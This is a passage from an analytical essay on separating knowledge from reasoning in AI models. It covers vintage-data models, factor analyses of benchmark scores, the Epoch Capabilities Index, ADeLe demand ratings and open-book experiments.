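Dunn's description fits a common reading of all these results, that models make discoveries by recombining an unusually broad store of knowledge. A number theorist may master two or three areas, while a model is trained on material from all of them. In Torres's summary, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observes that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. The four-dimensional spheres that OpenAI's model used to disprove another famous conjecture in December 2026 were also built with existing tools. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognized a programme she had helped to develop in one of the two proofs, which used objects she had defined with two colleagues.

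The alternative is that the discoveries come from reasoning, and stored knowledge only supports it. Recombining known steps is itself reasoning, so the disagreement is about whether the scarce part was knowing all the steps or working out which ones fit together and how.

Breadth of knowledge explains the Riemann proof better than the other two cases. The people who had failed to prove the cycle double cover conjecture already knew the theorems used in its proof. Vassilevska Williams already had the approach and knew Coppersmith's paper. Neither result required knowledge that the experts lacked, but they had not tried enough combinations and followed each one to the end.

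The models of 2023 already had enormous knowledge, as Patel said, but discovered almost nothing. Between then and 2026, developers trained models to reason at length and let many copies work together, so the history also suggests that these changes led to the later discoveries. But the same training probably also taught the models more proof techniques, and people began asking models to solve open problems. Nobody had given a 2023 model an open problem, 64 copies and an hour, although it would probably have failed.

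A mathematician could better separate knowledge from reasoning by recording, for each new proof, when the last idea it needed became available and who knew all of the ideas. Breadth of knowledge explains much of the models' success if they mostly solve problems that combine ideas from distant fields, but not if they also solve problems whose ideas every specialist has known for decades. Vassilevska Williams's method of supplying and withholding an idea is better still, because it changes one idea at a time. It would be more convincing if someone who didn't know the answer chose the documents.

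### Models that have read nothing recent

Researchers could also train models only on text from before a chosen date, as Evans proposes in *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model that had read nothing written after 1911 could not have memorized general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it worked out the theory from the physics of its day, that would be strong evidence of reasoning, and researchers would know exactly what text it had learned from. They could repeat the test on many discoveries, including ones that turned out to be easy.

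Evans names two obstacles: finding enough old text, and keeping later text out. A scanned book from 1900 may have an introduction from 1960.

The largest published attempt may be talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that talkie-lm trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation, so any difference between the two should come from their training data.

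No discovery has come out of it so far. The closest result is from a test in Python, a programming language from 1991, which talkie could learn only from example programs the testers showed it. The Decoder reports that it did far worse than modern models, although larger vintage models did steadily better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the best one, talkie had to decode a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet, and it did so by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program.

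This shows that a model can apply the idea of an inverse to a kind of text it has never read, which is a modest form of reasoning. This result does not help much with the dispute over breadth. Modern models of talkie's size do not solve famous open problems either, so its failure to do so could reflect weak reasoning as easily as a lack of modern knowledge. The chat version may also have absorbed ideas from after 1930, because its makers refined it using another language model's judgements.

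The public models in Vassilevska Williams's experiment were in effect vintage models too, but their training data ended a few months before the discovery rather than a century before. They reason far better than talkie, and nobody had to search old books for introductions added later. But excluding a few months of text removes very little accumulated knowledge. A longer gap would require a model as capable as those two but trained on nothing from, say, the last thirty years, and most of the text that developers now train on is more recent than that.

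## Finding knowledge and reasoning in the correlations among benchmarks

Vassilevska Williams separated knowledge from reasoning on one problem by giving models an idea in some runs and withholding it in others. Factor analysis can use the thousands of benchmark scores that testers have already published, without a new experiment. If knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, and some models are stronger in one than in the other, a model that does well on one knowledge test should usually do well on others, but less reliably on reasoning tests. Carroll identified his broad human abilities by looking for such patterns.

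### From a table of scores to dimensions

Suppose that four invented models take two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests.

| Model | Facts quiz | Vocabulary | Matrices | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 66 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| X | 50 | 56 | 60 | 66 |
| Y | 44 | 50 | 34 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 34 | 50 | 44 |

A researcher first standardizes the scores, subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores does not count more than the others. Every test here has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 9.9, so W's 66 on the facts quiz becomes 16 / 9.9, or about 1.6.

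The next step is to correlate every pair of tests. The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.82, as do the two reasoning tests. The correlation between a knowledge test and a reasoning test is only 0.40 on average.

The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the four tests that captures as much of the variance among the models as possible. In this table it is the plain average, which is 58 for W and X and 42 for Y and Z, and it accounts for 65% of the variance. The second dimension must capture as much of the remaining variance as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the difference between knowledge and reasoning scores, which accounts for another 26%. W and Y score 10 points higher on the knowledge tests than on the reasoning tests, and X and Z do the opposite.

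Finally, the researcher reads the loadings, which here are the correlations between each test and each dimension.

| Test | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Facts quiz | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vocabulary | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Matrices | 0.81 | −0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.81 | −0.51 |

The calculation does not use the tests' names. The researcher decides that the second dimension contrasts knowledge with reasoning after seeing that two tests have positive loadings on it and two have negative loadings.

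This version of the method is principal component analysis. Strict factor analysis adds an error term for each test, so that shared dimensions don't have to account for variation specific to one test. To decide how many dimensions to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares the dimensions with those found in random tables of the same shape and drops any that explain no more variation than would be expected by chance.

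A researcher could also describe the same table without a general dimension, using a knowledge factor and a reasoning factor with a correlation of 0.44. Both descriptions fit the scores equally well, so a researcher cannot tell from the scores alone whether the models have one general ability and a leaning toward knowledge or reasoning, or two overlapping abilities.

### One factor or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to finding a split between knowledge and reasoning, though it is one of the smallest studies. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. It labelled them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. Mathematics problems and abstract pattern puzzles loaded on the reasoning factor. Reading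 tests loaded on comprehension, as did WikiFact, a test of factual recall. The comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, close to the 0.44 in the invented table.

Some tests loaded on unexpected factors. TruthfulQA, which Burnell and colleagues had classed as a knowledge test, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. They suggest that its questions prompt models to repeat stored misconceptions, so a model has to reason its way to the right answer. That explanation works less well for a test of recognizing toxic comments, which also loaded heavily on reasoning. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor and lower on language modelling, so part of what looks like reasoning may be a tendency to follow instructions. The statistical fit was also poor, as expected with only 29 models, although a second method better suited to small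 samples produced a similar grouping.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-copies. They sorted 12 tests into four human abilities (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialized knowledge, and reading and writing) and expected to find a factor for each, with a general factor above them. The data didn't support this structure. Instead, they found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, more than is usual in people. They also found one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading, but no separate factor for reasoning.

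The correlations in Ilić and Gignac's data suggest why they found no reasoning factor. One of their three fluid reasoning tests was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a situation. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two, both mathematical, but at 0.83 to 0.86 with the three specialized knowledge tests and 0.95 with a reading test. In these models, HellaSwag was more closely related to knowledge and reading than to mathematical reasoning. Burnell had classed it as a test of domain knowledge, and it loaded on comprehension in that study. Ilić and Gignac concede that their reasoning tests were at best acceptable and included no matrix puzzles, so their failure to find a reasoning factor is weak evidence that none exists.

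More recent studies also found one large dimension, with at most a weak second one. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They also adapted three clinical tests, including Raven's matrices, but gave them to only ten models, too few for a factor analysis. Scores on the picture version of the matrices were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). This might reflect a separate reasoning ability, but it could equally reflect vision, because the models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests.

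Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The second was borderline distinguishable from chance under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on vision tests and very hard mathematics, so it did not contrast knowledge with reasoning. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

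### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is over how to describe the results. Burnell and colleagues reported three positively correlated factors and did not extract a general one, although a general factor could have summarized much of what the three shared. Ilić and Gignac included a general factor in their final model and looked for what it left unexplained.

The results also depend on which tests are included. A battery with eight knowledge tests and two reasoning tests will have a first dimension that mostly reflects knowledge, and a battery with only one reasoning test cannot yield a reasoning factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to this problem. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests diverse enough to cover human abilities, and covering AI abilities may require different tests.

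Existing benchmarks do not separate very cleanly into groups. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. That gap is much smaller than in the invented table, where the correlations were 0.82 and 0.40. Even if scores depend on two separate abilities, most benchmarks probably require both.

Random measurement error also lowers correlations, which makes any shared dimension look weaker. Most of Ilić and Gignac's tests were very reliable, and some had more than a thousand questions, which helps explain why their general factor was stronger than the human one. Leaderboard rankings as a whole are less reliable. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 leaderboard models in *AI Cartography* and concluded that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

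### Did the general factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

If reasoning models improved at reasoning without learning many more facts, benchmark scores should have become less correlated after these models appeared. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for this change in published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, divided into four periods. The table covers the models with complete scores on four benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

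| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

A large second component appeared in the last period. Krakauer interprets it as a contrast between "depth of search", where reasoning models do well, and "breadth of recall", which depends on what a model learned in training. This is very nearly the distinction between reasoning and knowledge, and it appeared when one would expect.

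The evidence for it is thin. With only four models, there can be at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and parallel analysis is impossible. Krakauer lists MATH and the science test GPQA as the tests of depth, but GPQA was not among the four benchmarks used for this period, which leaves MATH as the only test of depth. The tests of breadth include GSM8K and HumanEval, which few people would call tests of recall. By then, strong models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. When every model scores between 90% and 97%, much of the difference between them may be luck, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities have not changed.

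A second comparison used five benchmarks, including GPQA, and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories pursuing different designs after a time when all of them simply built larger models. He may be right, but with seven models per period, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The comparison also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the benchmarks measure the same thing in both periods, but a word problem that one generation of models had to work out may be routine for the next.

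Krakauer then removed the first component from the scores of all 19 models with complete data and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA were still positively correlated, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, while seven of the ten correlations were negative. He takes the negative ones as evidence that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. But removing a general component produces negative correlations almost automatically, because a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests that load about equally, the leftover correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positively correlated pairs are more interesting than the trade-offs, since the arithmetic did not require those particular tests to correlate. However, neither is a knowledge pair, and MMLU, the test that relies most on knowledge, did not pair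 with any other test.

### Size and release date

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that span a long time. Similarly, almost any two tests would correlate in a school that mixed six-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds, because the older children would do better on both. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains some of the general factor but far from all of it.

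Size could have a similar effect, since a model with more parameters tends to do better on most tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier researchers had mistaken size for a general ability. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. His "structured capabilities model" has two layers:

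ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error.

The first line lets size raise each ability by a different amount, and the remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The second line is ordinary factor analysis. Kearns estimates both together, with five abilities.

He also corrects for the limits of a percentage scale. A score cannot rise above 100%, so improvement looks slower near the top. Kearns therefore replaces each score with a quantity based on

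ln[(score − chance) / (1 − score)],

where chance is the score expected from guessing. If chance is zero, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 90%.

One factor dominated in ordinary factor analysis, but in the full model the explained variance was spread over three factors. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant factor, but his own comparison points to another explanation.

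| Version | Three largest factors' share of the explained variance |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16%, smaller |
| Transformed scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The large factor split into smaller factors when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding model size to the analysis made almost no further difference. A likely reason is that raw percentages make the relation between easy and hard tests nonlinear, although the study does not establish this.

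Including size did improve two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. This confirms that size helps to account for scores, which few researchers would dispute. Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one part of BIG-Bench Hard at a time and estimating the best models' scores on it from their other results. His statistical model was more accurate than one based on principal components on 12 of the 19 parts, and its average error was 1.16 compared with 1.47. Chance could easily have produced the difference (*p* = 0.64).

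When Kearns controlled for model size, the average correlation between parts of the benchmark fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Like release date, size leaves much of the general factor unexplained. Size may also cause general ability. If larger models are better at most things because they have learned more, or learned to reason better, then a general factor that tracks size reflects a real difference in ability.

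Kearns's three factors do not separate knowledge from reasoning either. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second common sense and detecting sarcasm, and the third keeping track of many steps. Scores on each factor begin to rise at a larger model size than scores on the one before. The factors may partly be groups of easy, medium and hard tests, since tests of similar difficulty tend to distinguish between the same models.

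Ilić and Gignac found that their knowledge and reading factor stopped rising at about 15 to 20 billion parameters, although one would expect larger models to store more facts. The general factor kept improving slowly. The knowledge and reading factor reflects only the differences between models that the general factor doesn't account for. The general factor probably already accounted for most of the differences in knowledge, which would make it a poor measure of reasoning.

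### Training towards the tests

Stored answers could also produce a general factor. A developer that collects more of the public web also collects more copies of public benchmarks. Its models would then recall more answers, and their scores on those benchmarks would rise together even if they reasoned no better than other developers' models. In the recall-or-solve formula, part of the general factor could be differences in *k*.

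Developers also deliberately work on many skills at once. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which each skill must be developed separately and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on computer tasks and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though a model could still apply what it learned from that data to other tasks. In the contingent world, a general factor would reflect how developers spend their budgets more than how models think.

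Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they cannot tell whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill acquired through training. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions. He proposed that experts write new IQ tests for the computer to take using only what its programmers had already given it. Factor analysis of public benchmarks cannot replace such a test, because scores can rise together whether models have learned the answers or can work them out.

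Factor analysis uses only differences between models, so an ability that all models have, or that none has, cannot appear as a factor. In 2023, language models solved almost none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so if a researcher had included them in a battery that year, the scores would have varied too little to correlate with anything. The analysis would have shown no ability to solve such puzzles because the models lacked it, but it will also show none once every leading model can solve them. The same applies to knowledge. If all developers train on much the same text, their models may share a vast store of facts that contributes to every score but does not appear as a factor.

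### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI treats the dominance of one dimension as useful in itself. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models released too far apart to have been tested on the same benchmarks. Benchmarks saturate within a year or two, and few testers still run 2023 tests on a 2026 model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams.

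According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

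A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives the number of models as 264. Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing scores zero, and keeps each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort.

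Because the estimates depend on one another, a model's index score can change even if nobody retests it, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Suppose an older model scored 50% on a benchmark, and several new models that do well on other benchmarks then struggle on it. The benchmark now looks harder, so the older model's 50% is more impressive and its estimated capability rises.

The scale can also stretch or shrink. It has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose these two models are 4 units apart on the raw scale. Each unit then equals 5 index points, and a model one unit above GPT-5 scores 155. If new data put the two models 5 units apart, each unit equals only 4 points, and a model still one unit above GPT-5 drops to 154.

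The index cannot distinguish between kinds of ability, because its formula gives each model a single ability score. It combines factual quizzes, such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified, with ARC-AGI puzzles. To tell whether a higher score came from knowledge or reasoning, researchers have to look at the separate benchmarks or rate how much knowledge and reasoning each question requires.

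## Rating how much knowledge and reasoning each question needs

The dimensions that factor analysis finds depend on which models and tests a researcher includes. An alternative is to choose the dimensions first and then rate how much of each a question requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

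### Eighteen scales

Five of the 18 scales cover knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences (including medicine and law), formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. Eleven cover abilities, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, forming new concepts and understanding other people's minds. The last two, Volume and Atypicality, rate how long a question takes and how unusual it is. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

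Each question is rated on every scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high demand). A written rubric describes each level and gives three examples. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the other scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

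They have not checked this rule against real people, and it looks doubtful at the lower levels. One level 2 question asks how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long becomes when enlarged to a width of 10 cm. Surely more than one person in ten can work out that the answer is 15 cm. The levels probably put questions in a sensible order, but the distances between them are less certain.

GPT-4o rated the questions. As a check, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A few ratings were far apart. For a question about the results of fertilization, the researchers rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

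In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues list the ratings for a question about a 58-year-old male patient.

| Demand level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Logical reasoning, understanding text, Atypicality |
| 2 | Quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, Volume |
| 1 | Writing, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
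| 0 | Forming concepts, spatial reasoning, other minds, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

The question requires some logic, but a model that gets it wrong most likely lacks the medical knowledge.

### From ratings to ability scores

To score a model on one scale, the researchers calculate how often it succeeds at each demand level, using only questions with no higher rating on any other scale. The question about the patient therefore counts only towards the applied sciences score, at level 5. Its rating of 3 for logical reasoning is not used, because failing the question would be weak evidence of poor logical reasoning.

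A computer then fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, using the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index but with a question's demand level in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If the curve has a steepness of 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 would succeed on 79% of questions at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

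The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has an ability score of 4.3 in natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that score. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. The ability score also doesn't depend on how other models did, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

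### Size and chain of thought

Zhou and colleagues scored 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Models with more parameters mostly scored higher on the knowledge scales. Models trained to write long chains of thought scored higher on reasoning and forming concepts. These included OpenAI's o1 and some small "distilled" models, which had learned from the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters reasoned better than its size would suggest, but its knowledge scores remained low.

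This is the pattern we would expect if knowledge and reasoning can grow separately, and it is clearer than anything factor analysis has produced. But the comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers told the other models to reason step by step too, but limited them to 2,000 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the reasoning models could write more, as in the chess study. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, but Zhou and colleagues warn in their 2025 preprint that only about 300 questions tested this.

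### What reasoning benchmarks demand

The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its developers say it does. Zhou and colleagues say the benchmark's questions should average at least level 2 on the scales it is meant to measure, with a standard deviation of at least 1 so that they cover a range of difficulty. The questions should average below level 2 on every other scale.

None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For the benchmarks selected here, the third column lists every scale on which the questions were demanding and varied enough to meet the first condition.

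| Benchmark | What its developers say it measures | Scales with demanding and varied questions |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied sciences, social sciences |
| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | Everyday knowledge, social sciences |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention |
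| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, forming concepts, attention, finding relevant information |

A model could improve on the first three by learning more facts, and its developer could report the gain as better reasoning.

The conditions are rather strict. A test of only very hard logic problems would fail the first one because its questions vary too little, and almost any word problem requires some reading. A benchmark's full profile is more informative than whether it passes.

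Tests that are all supposed to measure reasoning can differ in how much reasoning and knowledge they require. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH (a set of olympiad-style problems), 59.1% on the science test GPQA and 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logical reasoning. The easy OlymMATH problems are mostly at level 3 on both scales and the hard ones at level 4. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH problems, but the model scored slightly lower on it because it also requires a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science.

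The ratings explain the order of these scores better than their size. The model's abilities were 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming concepts. Each of these abilities, considered separately, implies that the model should solve more than half of the problems at level 4, but it solved 13% of the hard set. Perhaps meeting several demands close to a model's limit at once is much harder than meeting any one of them alone.

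### Papers for and against reasoning

Some researchers have concluded from benchmark scores that language models can reason, and others that they cannot. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated the questions behind both conclusions and found that the two sides had often tested different levels of the same abilities.

MATH-500, a favourite of the optimists, mostly requires levels 2 and 3 of quantitative and logical reasoning, along with some formal mathematics, so a high score is evidence of moderate reasoning at best. The pessimists could cite the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which only one of the models tested scored above 20%. Its six proof problems require levels 4 and 5 of reasoning, and nearly as high a level of mathematical knowledge. The same model could therefore score high on MATH-500 and low on the Olympiad.

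A third case is RIMO, a benchmark of olympiad problems with one part that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. RIMO's developers blamed weak mathematical reasoning for models' lower scores on the proofs, even though the two parts have similar ratings for reasoning. The proofs demand much more writing and more monitoring of one's own thinking, and the developers also graded them differently.

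Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums up the result as showing that AI can reason, but only to a point. That limit applies to the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Models have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. The claim that AI can reason also assumes that models use reasoning when they correctly answer questions with a high reasoning rating. Results on MATH-500 give good reason to doubt this, because a Qwen2.5 model could complete the text of more than half of the benchmark's questions word for word.

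### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions difficult, they should help predict which ones a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from its 18 demand levels and guessing rating. They measured how often the program gave a question the model had solved a higher chance than one it had failed, a test on which a coin toss would score 0.5.

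The program scored 0.84 on questions from tasks it had already seen, the same as a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions from the text of the question. On new tasks, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.74 for a program that used only a numerical summary of the words. On new benchmarks, it fell to 0.75, and the other two fell further. Once the ratings existed, the program took about four seconds to train on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

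Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

The supplement also reports what happens with fewer ratings.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
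| All except Atypicality, Volume and guessing | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only Atypicality, Volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating was nearly as useful for prediction as all 19 ratings. The predictions are therefore good evidence that the 19 ratings capture difficulty, but weaker evidence that they separate knowledge from reasoning.

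### Atypicality and stored answers

The Atypicality scale is meant to deal with contamination. A low rating means the question is a common type and has probably appeared in textbooks, tests or websites, so a model may have memorized the answer. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain GPT-4o's score of 98.3% on questions from the SAT, the American college admission test.

The rating is an educated guess based on the question's wording, since nobody compared the questions with any model's training data. An odd question copied to a hundred websites may get a high rating even though every model has memorized it. GPT-4o and the researchers can also disagree. GPT-4o gave a 5 to a question about where the film director Lotte Reiniger lived in 1980, while the researchers gave it a 3.

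A larger problem is that the correction works for predictions but hardly at all for ability scores. The prediction program can learn that a model does better on familiar questions. But to calculate an ability score for logical reasoning at level 4, the researchers drop questions with any other rating above 4, including Atypicality. This removes the most unusual questions and keeps the most familiar ones, where a recalled answer counts as successful reasoning. To exclude recalled answers, a tester would have to keep only questions with high Atypicality.

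### A rating describes the question

Even an accurate rating reflects only what a question would normally demand, and a model may reach the answer another way. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question that asks for the distance between two remote villages. The solver is supposed to find angles and other distances in several documents and calculate the answer, allowing for the curvature of the earth. A model with enough geographical knowledge might already know the distance. The question would still have high ratings for attention and quantitative reasoning, so the model would get credit for both.

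Stored procedures are even harder to exclude, because Zhou and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint, define logical reasoning to include matching and applying rules, procedures and algorithms. The knowledge scales mainly capture facts and concepts, so much of what a model has learned about how to solve problems ends up in its reasoning score. The scale for forming new concepts comes closer to measuring reasoning as working out something that is not stored, but its ratings correlate at more than 0.8 with the logical reasoning ratings.

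The method can also give a misleading profile of a model with uneven abilities. In another example from the Policy Lab's analysis, a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences but only 1 in natural sciences. It fails a question that requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences, almost certainly because it is weak in natural sciences. The method records a failure in formal sciences and ignores the question when it scores natural sciences.

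The first version of ADeLe also stops at level 5 and has few good questions even there. The best of the 15 models still solved many of them, so their abilities were estimated at above 5. Such estimates depend partly on an artificial point that the researchers added to every curve, which sets success to zero at level 20. The rule of thumb puts a problem that only one living person could solve at about level 11, so a set of questions that ends at level 5 is of little use for measuring models that prove open conjectures.

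### Ten human abilities in one percentage

Another way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to test each on its own, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) proposes. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy to choose ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

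| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, only 1 came from knowledge and 7 came from on-the-spot reasoning. But GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points for knowledge, so GPT-5 could have gained at most 2 there, however much its knowledge had grown. The 6 points gained in mathematics could have come from better reasoning, more learned methods or both.

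The total has drawn more criticism than the profile. Fares Fourati objected in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that adding the scores assumes a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system that scored 90% in total but could not store new memories would have a kind of amnesia.

Other averages give very different totals. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. Zhou and colleagues tried three averages for combining a model's abilities into a single prediction for each question. The one that best distinguished successes from failures lay between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. Applying it to the scores in the table gives GPT-4 about 5% and GPT-5 about 39%.

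Whichever average is used, the total doesn't show which ability improved. If GPT-5's successor reached 60%, the gain might come from better reasoning or from better audio processing.

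## Adding or removing knowledge and watching the reasoning

Even accurate ratings of a question do not show what a model used to answer it. An experiment can provide better evidence by changing what the model knows and checking whether its reasoning also changes.

### Handing over the facts

An open-book test gives the model a document with the facts it needs, and a closed-book test does not. A model that fails a question closed-book but answers it correctly open-book probably lacked a fact, while one that fails under both conditions probably could not work out the answer from the facts.

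*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports results for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. The model scored 80.4% unaided and 88.8% when given the relevant fact. If the fact never turned a right answer into a wrong one, missing facts explain 43% of the model's unaided errors (8.4 of 19.6 percentage points). The rest may be failed inferences, although some questions could need a second fact that the model wasn't given.

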